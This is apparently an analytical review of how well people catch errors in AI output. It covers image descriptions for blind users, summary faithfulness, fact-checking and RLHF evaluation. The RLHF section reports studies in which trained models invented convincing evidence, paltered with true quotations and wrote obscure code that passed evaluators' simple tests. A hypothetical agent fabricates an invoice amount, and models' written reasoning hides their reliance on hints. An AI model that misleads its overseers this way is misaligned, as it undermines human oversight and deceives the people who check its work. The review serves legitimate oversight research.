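People also tested tools on things they already knew. One interviewee tried Be My AI, an image-description service for blind people, in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell. A person can use a test like this to judge how far to trust the tool in general, but not to check whether its next description, of a bar they have never visited, is correct.

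Asking a sighted person is the closest substitute for seeing the image. One interviewee doubted a description that put a vending machine in a staff room, asked a colleague, and learned that the machine was there. However, help isn't always available, and people don't always want it. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% of respondents mostly preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, while 44% leaned towards human help when accuracy mattered most.

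Many people check a description by taking more photographs. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One usually takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times. Another scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI description matches it. The interviewees often blamed themselves for wrong answers, assuming they had taken a bad picture.

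Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind people, and counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. GPT-4.1, the best of the four, was correct for 98.5% of clear photographs and 74.9% of those with problems such as blur or bad framing. The researchers had kept only photographs in which they could identify the product themselves, so the information was in the pictures and the model failed to extract it.

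Users can also question the model. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and have the model correct itself to maroon. But the user's only reason to prefer the second answer is that it came later. Follow-up answers may also be less reliable than the first description. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a two-week diary study with 20 blind and low-vision people, initial descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22% of answers to follow-up questions contained hallucinations. Participants still reported high trust and satisfaction.

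### Comparing several answers

A person who can't see an image can check a description of it against other descriptions. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a system that automates this comparison. The system has GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe an image three times. Another model then splits the nine descriptions into single facts, groups the ones about the same thing and merges them into one text, in which a table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". The system also briefly summarizes where the models agree, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

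Fifteen participants, nine totally blind and six with some light perception, looked for unreliable claims about nine deliberately difficult images. A claim counted as unreliable if it was probably false, impossible to verify from the image, or an opinion. Participants had up to four minutes per image. Each person got a single description for three of the images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text with its summary for the rest.

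| | Single description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or unverifiable claims correctly flagged, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged text as with a single description. That figure includes opinions and false alarms, but correct flags of false or unverifiable claims rose about as much, from 18 to 91. Wrong flags grew more slowly than correct ones, so participants did not just become suspicious of everything.

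The fivefold rise could, though, come from there being more errors to find rather than a better chance of catching any given one. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so probably more errors. Suppose a single description has two errors and nine descriptions have ten different errors in total. A person who catches half the errors in each case will flag one and then five, a fivefold increase with no change in the rate of detection. The experiment can't separate this effect from better detection without a count of the errors in each condition.

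The participants' reasons are better evidence that the comparison helped. With a single description, they flagged claims mostly for lack of detail and sometimes for tentative wording, neither of which is strong evidence that a claim is false. One person considered the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors in the study. With several descriptions, participants based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies between them. This led to some false alarms. One person flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. It is easy to mistake an omission for a contradiction in a list of differences.

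### Errors that the answers share

Comparing answers exposes an error only if the answers differ. Suppose one app describes 100 products and gets 20 wrong, and the user runs every photograph through a second app (the numbers are invented):

| | First app right | First app wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second app gives the same answer | 70 | 8 |
| Second app gives a different answer | 10 | 12 |

A user who accepts an answer only when the apps agree will reject 12 of the 20 errors, but will also reject 10 right answers. The user will still accept the other eight errors, a false positive rate of 40%, and will now do so with a second app's agreement. Adding a third app with the same weakness would not catch those eight. It might make matters worse, because a user who has asked three apps will probably feel surer than one who has asked only one.

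Different models can make the same error. Garg and colleagues include a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, which Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 and Molmo all identified as Pepsi and GPT-4.1 identified as Dr Pepper. Someone who consulted the first three models would have found unanimous agreement on the wrong brand, and adding GPT-4.1 would still have left a majority for Pepsi. All the models received the same flawed photograph, and they may well have learned similar associations from similar training data, such as linking blue packaging and the word "zero" with Pepsi.

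The value of a second answer therefore depends on whether it could be wrong for a different reason. Asking the same model again changes very little. Huh and colleagues had GPT-4 select the most consistent of five answers from the same model, but this did not make the models any better at declining unanswerable questions. A different model can expose mistakes peculiar to the first, as a new photograph can for mistakes caused by the angle or blur. In another case from Garg and colleagues, all four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a photograph that was blurred, turned sideways and missing half of the first letter. When a second photograph included the whole letter, three of the four identified the box correctly, even though the photograph was still blurred and sideways.

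A barcode scan identifies the product through a database, so it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the packaging. If the scan and a description both give "beans", they are unlikely to both be wrong. But the barcode doesn't give the expiration date, and some products are missing from the database. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person who had this problem with goods from a Mexican shop.

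Descriptions can also omit the same detail, which leaves the user nothing to compare. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people explored 3D models by questioning a sighted researcher, who answered from a script. They formed a reasonable general impression of the models but had trouble specifying changes, partly because they were unaware of features they had not thought to ask about.

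### How blind users differ from other evaluators

Of these studies, only VizWiz-LF withheld the image at random from half of a group of similar people, and it did so only with sighted evaluators. Huh and colleagues found that blind evaluators considered incorrect answers more plausible, and extra details less relevant, than sighted evaluators did. They concluded that sighted people without the image are a poor stand-in for blind users. The reverse is presumably also true, so we can't assume that the miss rate among blind users applies to a sighted evaluator or an AI judge working from text alone.

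It isn't obvious whether blind users would miss more or fewer mistakes than remote evaluators. Blind users often choose the question, know the room and can pick up the object, so they have evidence that a remote evaluator lacks. They also have practice in noticing the tools' common problems, such as trouble with numbers. But they are trying to finish a task, such as cooking dinner, while a paid evaluator's job is to find mistakes. Some participants had partial sight, and at least one person in the object-recognition study used it to check the app's answers. The miss rate on similar objects may therefore be higher than half for people with no sight.

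The samples of 12, 15 and 20 people are small, and most participants already used such tools regularly. The sighted ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people who can see an image often disagree about whether its description contains an error.

The tools have also changed since the object-recognition study, whose classifier could only choose among 15 names. A vision-language model can add convincing detail to a wrong name. Newer models make fewer gross errors, such as mistaking green beans for spark plugs, which one respondent reported in a survey by Garg and colleagues. Touch would expose that mistake immediately, but it would not have helped another respondent, whose tool identified canned pears as canned peaches in a household where one person is severely allergic to peaches.

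## Checking text when the source is supplied, missing or too long to read

Errors in text are often hard to spot because the wrong word fits the sentence as well as the right one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five models from early 2026 write an abstract of their paper, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, before its release. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the researchers had measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, when they had used Krippendorff's alpha, and that there were eight linguistic metrics instead of seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the name of a fact-checking tool from FaStFact to FactCheck. The researchers list eight errors across the five short abstracts.

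A reader who has the paper can check each of these by looking up one passage, but with only two minutes might catch the kappa error and miss the other two. A reader without the paper has no basis for judging them, since many papers use kappa and eight metrics is as believable as seven.

### A summary beside its source

Checking a summary is like checking an image description, except that finding the relevant part of the source takes much longer. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) shortened this task for untrained online workers. Each worker judged one sentence of a news summary and saw only the nine article sentences that software ranked closest to it in meaning. Three workers judged each sentence, and all of them had passed a qualifying test with a pass rate of only about 15%.

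Professional news editors had already judged seven sets of 150 summaries, comparing each full summary with the full article. The share of summaries they found error-free in each set correlated at 0.88 with the online workers' share. The researchers also sent one set of 600 summaries to online workers twice, several weeks apart. The workers judged 91.2% correct the first time and 92.0% the second.

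The first round flagged about 53 of the 600 summaries and the second about 48. These results are reassuring about averages, but they don't show that people agreed about particular summaries. If the two rounds had flagged entirely different summaries, about 101 verdicts would have changed and the percentages would be the same. The overlap was presumably large, but confirming that would require the individual verdicts.

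The nine-sentence extract reduces the effort of checking, but it can omit some of the information the model had. Suppose a summary states that the mayor opposes a new tram line, but the article mentions near the end that "she has since dropped her objections". The software might leave that sentence out because it contains neither "mayor" nor "tram".

Summaries that reword the source more are wrong more often. When Dreyer and colleagues pushed a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles to copy long phrases, people judged 94.8% of its summaries consistent with the article. When they pushed it to reword heavily, the share fell to 76.7%. One of their examples is an article about a panda cub that made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. In the most heavily reworded summary, the cub is born on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. An evaluator who searches the article for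 "Wednesday" and "five-minute" will find both, and could easily accept the summary without noticing that they describe the debut.

Liu and colleagues had people read longer and more varied material, including Chinese web novels and European Union laws. Evaluators saw the source document with six summaries, one by a person and five by models, and scored each from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and three other qualities. Agreement on faithfulness was between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the dataset. (Krippendorff's alpha works much like kappa but can handle more than two evaluators and graded scores.)

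That is good agreement, but the researchers had partly selected for it. They accepted only 167 of 787 candidates, those whose scores on 20 trial documents were similar to an expert's, and later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the others'. Agreement also can't show whether people read a long novel extract to the end before they scored its summaries.

Evaluators also agree well when they have a correct answer to compare with. For *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025), GPT-4 inserted errors into true sentences about people's lives. Two native speakers saw the original and altered sentences side by side and labelled the type of error. Kappa was 0.72 for Arabic, 0.75 for English and 0.81 for Turkish. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for dialogue summaries and answers to questions, and kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi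 to 0.83 for English.

In one altered sentence, the tide of the war turns "with Japan" instead of "against Japan". The change is easy to see when the original is next to it. An evaluator working from a long history of the war would first have to find the passage, a step the side-by-side design removes. The design also assumes that someone already has the correct sentence, in which case there is little need to check the model's.

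None of these agreement figures gives the share of wrong summaries that people accept.

### Faithful and true

A source settles whether a claim is faithful, meaning that the source supports it. It doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Suppose a model summarises the bridge inspection report from the first section (the details are invented):

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The report supports it** | The railings have rusted | A bearing has cracked, which the inspectors recorded by mistake |
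| **The report doesn't support it** | The bridge opened in 1964, which the report never mentions | The bridge has five spans, when the report and the bridge both have four |

An evaluator with only the report can tell which row a claim belongs in, but not always which column. This is easy to overlook because researchers use "factuality" in different senses. Dreyer and colleagues use it for consistency with the article, while Liu and colleagues use it for claims that hold up against outside evidence as well.

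The choice can reverse a comparison between people and models. Liu and colleagues ran four automatic tools that split a summary into small claims and check each one. Normally the tools could use both the source document and the web. The researchers then switched off web search, so any claim the source didn't support counted against the summary. The scores below are averages over the four tools, where 1 means the source supported every claim.

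| Summaries of | Written by people | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Scientific papers, for the general public | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| Several news articles on one event | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Videos of research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| European Union laws | 0.850 | 0.787 |

Human-written summaries scored higher on four of the five datasets. On the scientific papers, they scored below every one of the five models. People who write about science for the public often add background that the paper takes for granted, such as what a protein does, and the source-only check counted these additions as errors. When the researchers switched the web search back on, the human score for this dataset rose to about the level of the other four. This suggests that most of the additions were true. (The tools all relied on GPT-5.4, which had also written some of the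 summaries, so the scores are not fully independent of the models they compare.)

Human evaluators gave the opposite verdict on the same kind of summary. With the paper in front of them, they rated the human-written summaries of a sample of 24 scientific papers 0.37 points more faithful than the models' average. They may have accepted the background information because they recognised it as accurate, or they may not have noticed that it was missing from the paper.

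Developers who train on such judgments therefore need to decide how evaluators should treat true claims that are not in the source. If evaluators mark every unsupported claim as an error, a model will learn to leave out explanations that readers would find useful. Leaving them out may be right for a summary of a law, and the instructions for four of the datasets did forbid outside information. If evaluators accept additions that seem plausible, checking against the source will no longer catch claims that are plausible but made up.

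### The same claims with and without evidence

To measure how much a source helps, researchers could give different people the same model outputs and vary only whether they see the source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) came close to this, but people rather than a model wrote the claims in its experiment. They based the claims on Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to judge, and half were false.

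Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search system ranked as most relevant. A third group saw a verdict and explanation for each claim from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had been given the same ten passages. The table gives the share of claims that each group judged correctly.

| Shown with the claim | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
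|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The second group had the same passages as the model, while the third had only the model's explanation. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, and the group with the explanation took less than half as long. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had seen neither the passages nor the explanation. They often said they followed it because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

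A better model would hide this problem. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If it had been right about 95%, and people had relied on it just as much, their overall accuracy would have been:

```
0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 0.84
```

That would be an improvement on 74% for most purposes, but not for overseeing the model, because people would still accept 65% of the wrong explanations.

The passages did less than they might have. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed, but a coin toss gets half of true-or-false questions right, so 73% is not as close to that ceiling as it seems. As a rough correction, suppose that people either know the answer or guess:

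```
accuracy       = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ 2
share known    = 2 × accuracy − 1

claim only     = 2 × 0.59 − 1 = 0.18
with passages  = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46
```

By this measure, the passages raised the share of claims that people could really judge from 18% to 46%, well short of 81.5%. Limited effort is probably part of the reason. People had no time limit but spent about two and a half minutes on the task. The ten passages averaged 188 words each, so reading them all in that time would mean reading about 750 words a minute, much faster than most people read.

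### Searching for evidence

Evaluators who check factual answers often have no source but can look for one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people search the web to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. On average they were right 75.1% of the time, judged against labels from more careful human raters. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so the other 24.9% includes those responses as well as incorrect verdicts.

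Each sentence had about five ratings, and taking the most common one raised accuracy to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time on a yes-or-no question and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The comparison is only approximate because the raters chose among more than two labels, but it suggests that many of them got the same sentences wrong. Some claims are hard for everyone, and people who type similar words into a search engine will read similar pages.

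An AI checker that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. People did better only on the 280 sentences the checker was least confident about, where their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the checker had found, but not its verdict. That two-point gain means people got about 85% of the 280 sentences right, up from 71%. Much of their difficulty had therefore been in finding the evidence. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice.

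Some studies leave out undecided cases. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked six people to label sentences from a model's answers as factual or not, using a search engine if needed. Of the 120 judgments, 25 were "unable to decide". That label was meant for sentences that made no claim, but people could have had other reasons for choosing it. The researchers dropped those 25 and compared the rest with an automatic checker's labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for one system and 0.65 for another. If some of the 25 were claims that people had searched for and failed to settle, these figures exclude some of the claims that were hardest to check.

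### Three minutes with the whole story

In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had the full QuALITY story beside the model's output, so they didn't have to search for it. But they had only three minutes, far too little to read the whole story. The researchers wanted to know how RLHF would affect a model when its evaluators work under such limits.

For the story questions, the researchers first taught a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to choose one of two answers and argue for its choice. They then trained it with RLHF in two separate ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models on any subject.

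A third experiment used programming problems and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers used a substitute. In a pilot, evaluators had typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

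Thirty-five people judged the story answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. The researchers had already removed candidates who simply agreed with the model. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

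| | Stories, QuALITY reward | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so evaluators approved more answers from a model that was hardly any better. The false positive rate rose by about 24 points in both story experiments and by 18 points in programming. With the QuALITY reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than someone tossing a coin. (An evaluator who was unsure about a correct answer also counted as wrong, which inflates the error rate a little.)

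Carelessness doesn't explain the change. People used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate also rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones (71% and 76% in the two story experiments and 90% in programming).

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see what RLHF had changed. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but before RLHF the inventions were sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer, and afterwards they were more convincing. In one case, the model argued that open-access journals would bring publishers more money and backed this with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics. Arguments for wrong answers had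 also become more consistent. The earlier model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the error easy to catch.

Some of the misleading evidence was real. One question asked whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines from the story that seemed to support this, such as one about ruling from "beyond the stars". An evaluator who looks up such a quotation will find it and may take that as confirmation. They would need to know the rest of the story to see that the quotation misleads. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a related tactic, paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In an experiment where people made decisions after talking to an AI assistant, paltering did nearly twice as much harm to those decisions after RLHF as before.

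After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs misled evaluators by often passing all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's incorrect programs tended to fail the first one. The programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to depend on tests even more. In one comparison, evaluators recognized the program from before RLHF as incorrect, although it passed 58.3% of the official tests, but accepted the one from after RLHF, which passed 26.8%.

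As a check, the researchers also rewarded the models for being correct, using the official answers and the full set of tests. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although a similar one had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

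### What the reward model could see

A later test changes how much one can conclude from these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that they reviewed the code and repeated one of the experiments. They found that the evaluators had the whole story, but each reward model received the question, the two options and the argument without any of the story. It could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right.

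The model in training saw little more, because the code cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model could still learn to be persuasive even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

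They then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story for both models, this time using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and letting it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But the model no longer became less accurate as its reward increased, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

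Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models' information on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But a person with three minutes and the story can look up a quotation, which the reward models couldn't do. The evaluation, which gave people the story but little time, therefore didn't reproduce the lack of information in training.

This doesn't invalidate the human measurements. People who had the story and three minutes accepted 41 to 47% of the wrong answers from the models before RLHF, and a larger share from the trained models, whatever had gone into the training. But the study is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the QuALITY reward or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the code for that experiment had cut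 off about a third of the problem descriptions. The models were also small, even for 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Agents' logs and screens

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, opening pages and editing files, can leave an evaluator with far more to read than a story. Suppose an agent has to copy the totals from 60 invoices into a spreadsheet. The evaluator has the invoices, a log of 400 steps and a screenshot for each step. At step 212, an invoice failed to open, and the agent made up a plausible amount.

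The log records the failure, so there is no information gap. But an evaluator who reads 40 of the 400 steps at random has a 10% chance of reading the step where the failure occurred. If they would recognise the problem nine times out of ten, their chance of catching it is 9%. Most people would probably look instead at the final screen, which shows 60 rows and no empty cells, or read the agent's own account of what it did. If that account omits the failed invoice, the evaluator is again trusting the model's account, even though the evidence is available in the log.

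The programming experiment is the closest parallel in the study by Wen and colleagues. Evaluators could run the code as often as they liked in ten minutes, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the model was trained with RLHF and 48% after. Counting the rows of a spreadsheet is like one of the evaluators' simple tests, because it can show that an agent stopped halfway but not that it made up a number. To find the invented amount without reading the whole log, a reviewer could compare a random sample of rows with the invoices, but a sample of six would have only a one in ten chance of including the bad row.

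## When the evaluator has the same input and still misses the error

More time helps evaluators catch some errors, but not all. With enough hours, a patient reviewer could read all 400 steps of the agent's log and compare every invoice with the spreadsheet. However, an evaluator can have the model's exact input and lack the knowledge to interpret it, or miss a visible problem while concentrating on something else. A model may also use features that people can't see. And an evaluator can correctly confirm an answer that the model reached without using the input.

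### Missing knowledge

Someone who can't tell lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) from blood vessels lacks the skill to find them on a CT scan. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists were better at finding nodules than people without medical training.

Missing knowledge is harder to notice when the model's final answer is right. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected exam questions with images from 30 college subjects, along with mathematics questions about diagrams and charts. A vision-language model wrote ten answers to each question, with its reasoning, and the researchers picked one that ended in the right answer and one that didn't. They paid specialists $250 an hour to read the reasoning. The specialists found flaws behind so many of the right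 answers that the researchers discarded 40% of the samples.

A non-specialist with the image, the question and the answer key would have had little reason to reject those answers. The figure comes from models available in 2024 and depends on how strict the specialists were, so it is weak evidence of how often current models reason badly. But it shows how much an evaluator can miss by checking only the conclusion.

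Developers can close this gap by hiring specialists or training evaluators, as Cen and colleagues did for camera movements, but only if someone already has the knowledge.

### Missed attention

In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, and the last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, as did all 25 untrained people who took the same test. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it.

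So an evaluator can have the evidence, look at the right part of it and know what a gorilla looks like, and still miss the gorilla. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on another task.

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic test than the gorilla study, using abnormalities that radiologists need to report. They had 50 radiologists mark lung nodules on seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. While searching for nodules, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes.

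Physician's Weekly summarises a follow-up study in which 30 radiologists were asked to search for a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Radiologists weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, but the fall from 66% to 3% in the share who missed the mass is hard to explain by the choice of radiologists. In the first study, neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss it.

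Hults and colleagues describe a similar contrast with brain scans. Specialists who read the scans of 60 patients in the routine way missed known lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

None of these studies involved checking a model's output, but that task is closely similar. An evaluator who checks a description claim by claim looks for whatever each claim mentions. Suppose a model writes "no lung nodules" about the scan with the breast mass. The evaluator searches for nodules, finds none and correctly marks the sentence as true. This is the same narrow task that led two-thirds of the radiologists to miss the mass.

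### Features that people cannot see

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient from a given racial group higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On chest X-rays, the models' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

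The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body type together reached only about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, left the score for Black patients at about 0.95. The models even did well on images filtered so heavily that the researchers and radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays.

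Two results were weaker. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, and an earlier study by other researchers, which used 1,296 X-rays from a different source, reported 0.66.

The evidence that radiologists can't do the same is weaker. The paper reports no experiment testing this, and refers instead to a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that it is almost impossible. The preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, said that clinical experts cannot recognise race from such images, but the published version says they often cannot.

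Some direct evidence about people comes from work on retinal photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted patients' sex from photographs of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.93. It was right for 78.6% of photographs from an outside clinic. A later paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, cites perception experiments in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance.

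Predicting race or sex correctly isn't an error in itself, but a model may use the hidden feature when it makes a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues trained a model to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race from what the model had learned. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. This shows that the disease model contained information about race without having been trained to find it, but not that it used that information to detect disease.

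The preprint warns that if a model used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists with the same data could not tell. That is partly right. A radiologist who rereads an X-ray can still notice that the model has missed a tumour. What the X-rays don't reveal is who the misses affect. Suppose a model examines 1,000 patients who all have a disease (the numbers are invented):

| | Patients | Missed by the model | Share missed |
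|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| White patients | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

An evaluator who rereads every X-ray without making a mistake will find all 50 misses, but won't know that the model misses the disease six times as often in Black patients. Sharing the model's input isn't enough to reveal this, because the evaluator also needs the patients' recorded race, which the model never received explicitly. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including self-reported race in medical image datasets where possible.

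### Answers that do not depend on the image

Sometimes the model has less information than the evaluator thinks. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000 before the model processes it, the lettering on a street sign may shrink from 20 pixels high to five. An evaluator who can read the sign in the original will assume that the model read it too, when the model may have guessed the name from the rest of the scene.

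A model can also answer from general knowledge. If asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, it could answer "yellow" without processing the photograph. An evaluator who sees a yellow banana will mark the answer as right, but won't learn whether the model can recognise a green one.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images in 20 categories, but left out the images and gave no hint that anything was missing. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90 to 100% of the time.

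Many of the answers were also right. The researchers ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any X-rays, it beat the leading vision-language models on new questions from the same benchmark and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

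The 70 to 80% includes some lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with the images and 60% without them, which gives a ratio of 75%. Correcting for guesses as with the Wikipedia claims, but with four options instead of two, gives a lower ratio:

```
share known    = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

with images    = (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.73
without images = (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.47

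ratio          = 0.47 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 64%
```

That is still a lot, but a model that can answer without an image may use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess the diagnosis from a patient's age may still read the scan.

How much an image matters depends on the question. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on four of those benchmarks.

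| Benchmark | Task | With the image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | Count objects | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about geometric shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| MMMU | Answer questions from many academic subjects | 46.5% | 42.7% |

A correct count is therefore good evidence that the model used the photograph, while a correct answer on MMMU is only weak evidence. The MMMU average also hides differences between models. The three InternVL3.5 models did better without the images, but the Qwen3-VL models lost about a fifth of their accuracy. Across all nine benchmarks, larger models depended on the images slightly less, perhaps because they know more.

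In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator can tell from a model's written reasoning if the model used the image. They added misleading text hints to mathematics problems shown entirely in an image, and the hints still swayed the models.

The written reasoning only sometimes revealed that an answer had come from the hint. Models trained to reason at length were more likely to mention the hint, but their long, fluent explanations could also make an answer taken from the hint appear to follow from the diagram. The other models mentioned the hint less explicitly, though their shorter explanations sometimes contradicted the image in ways an evaluator could notice.

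### AI models as judges of image descriptions

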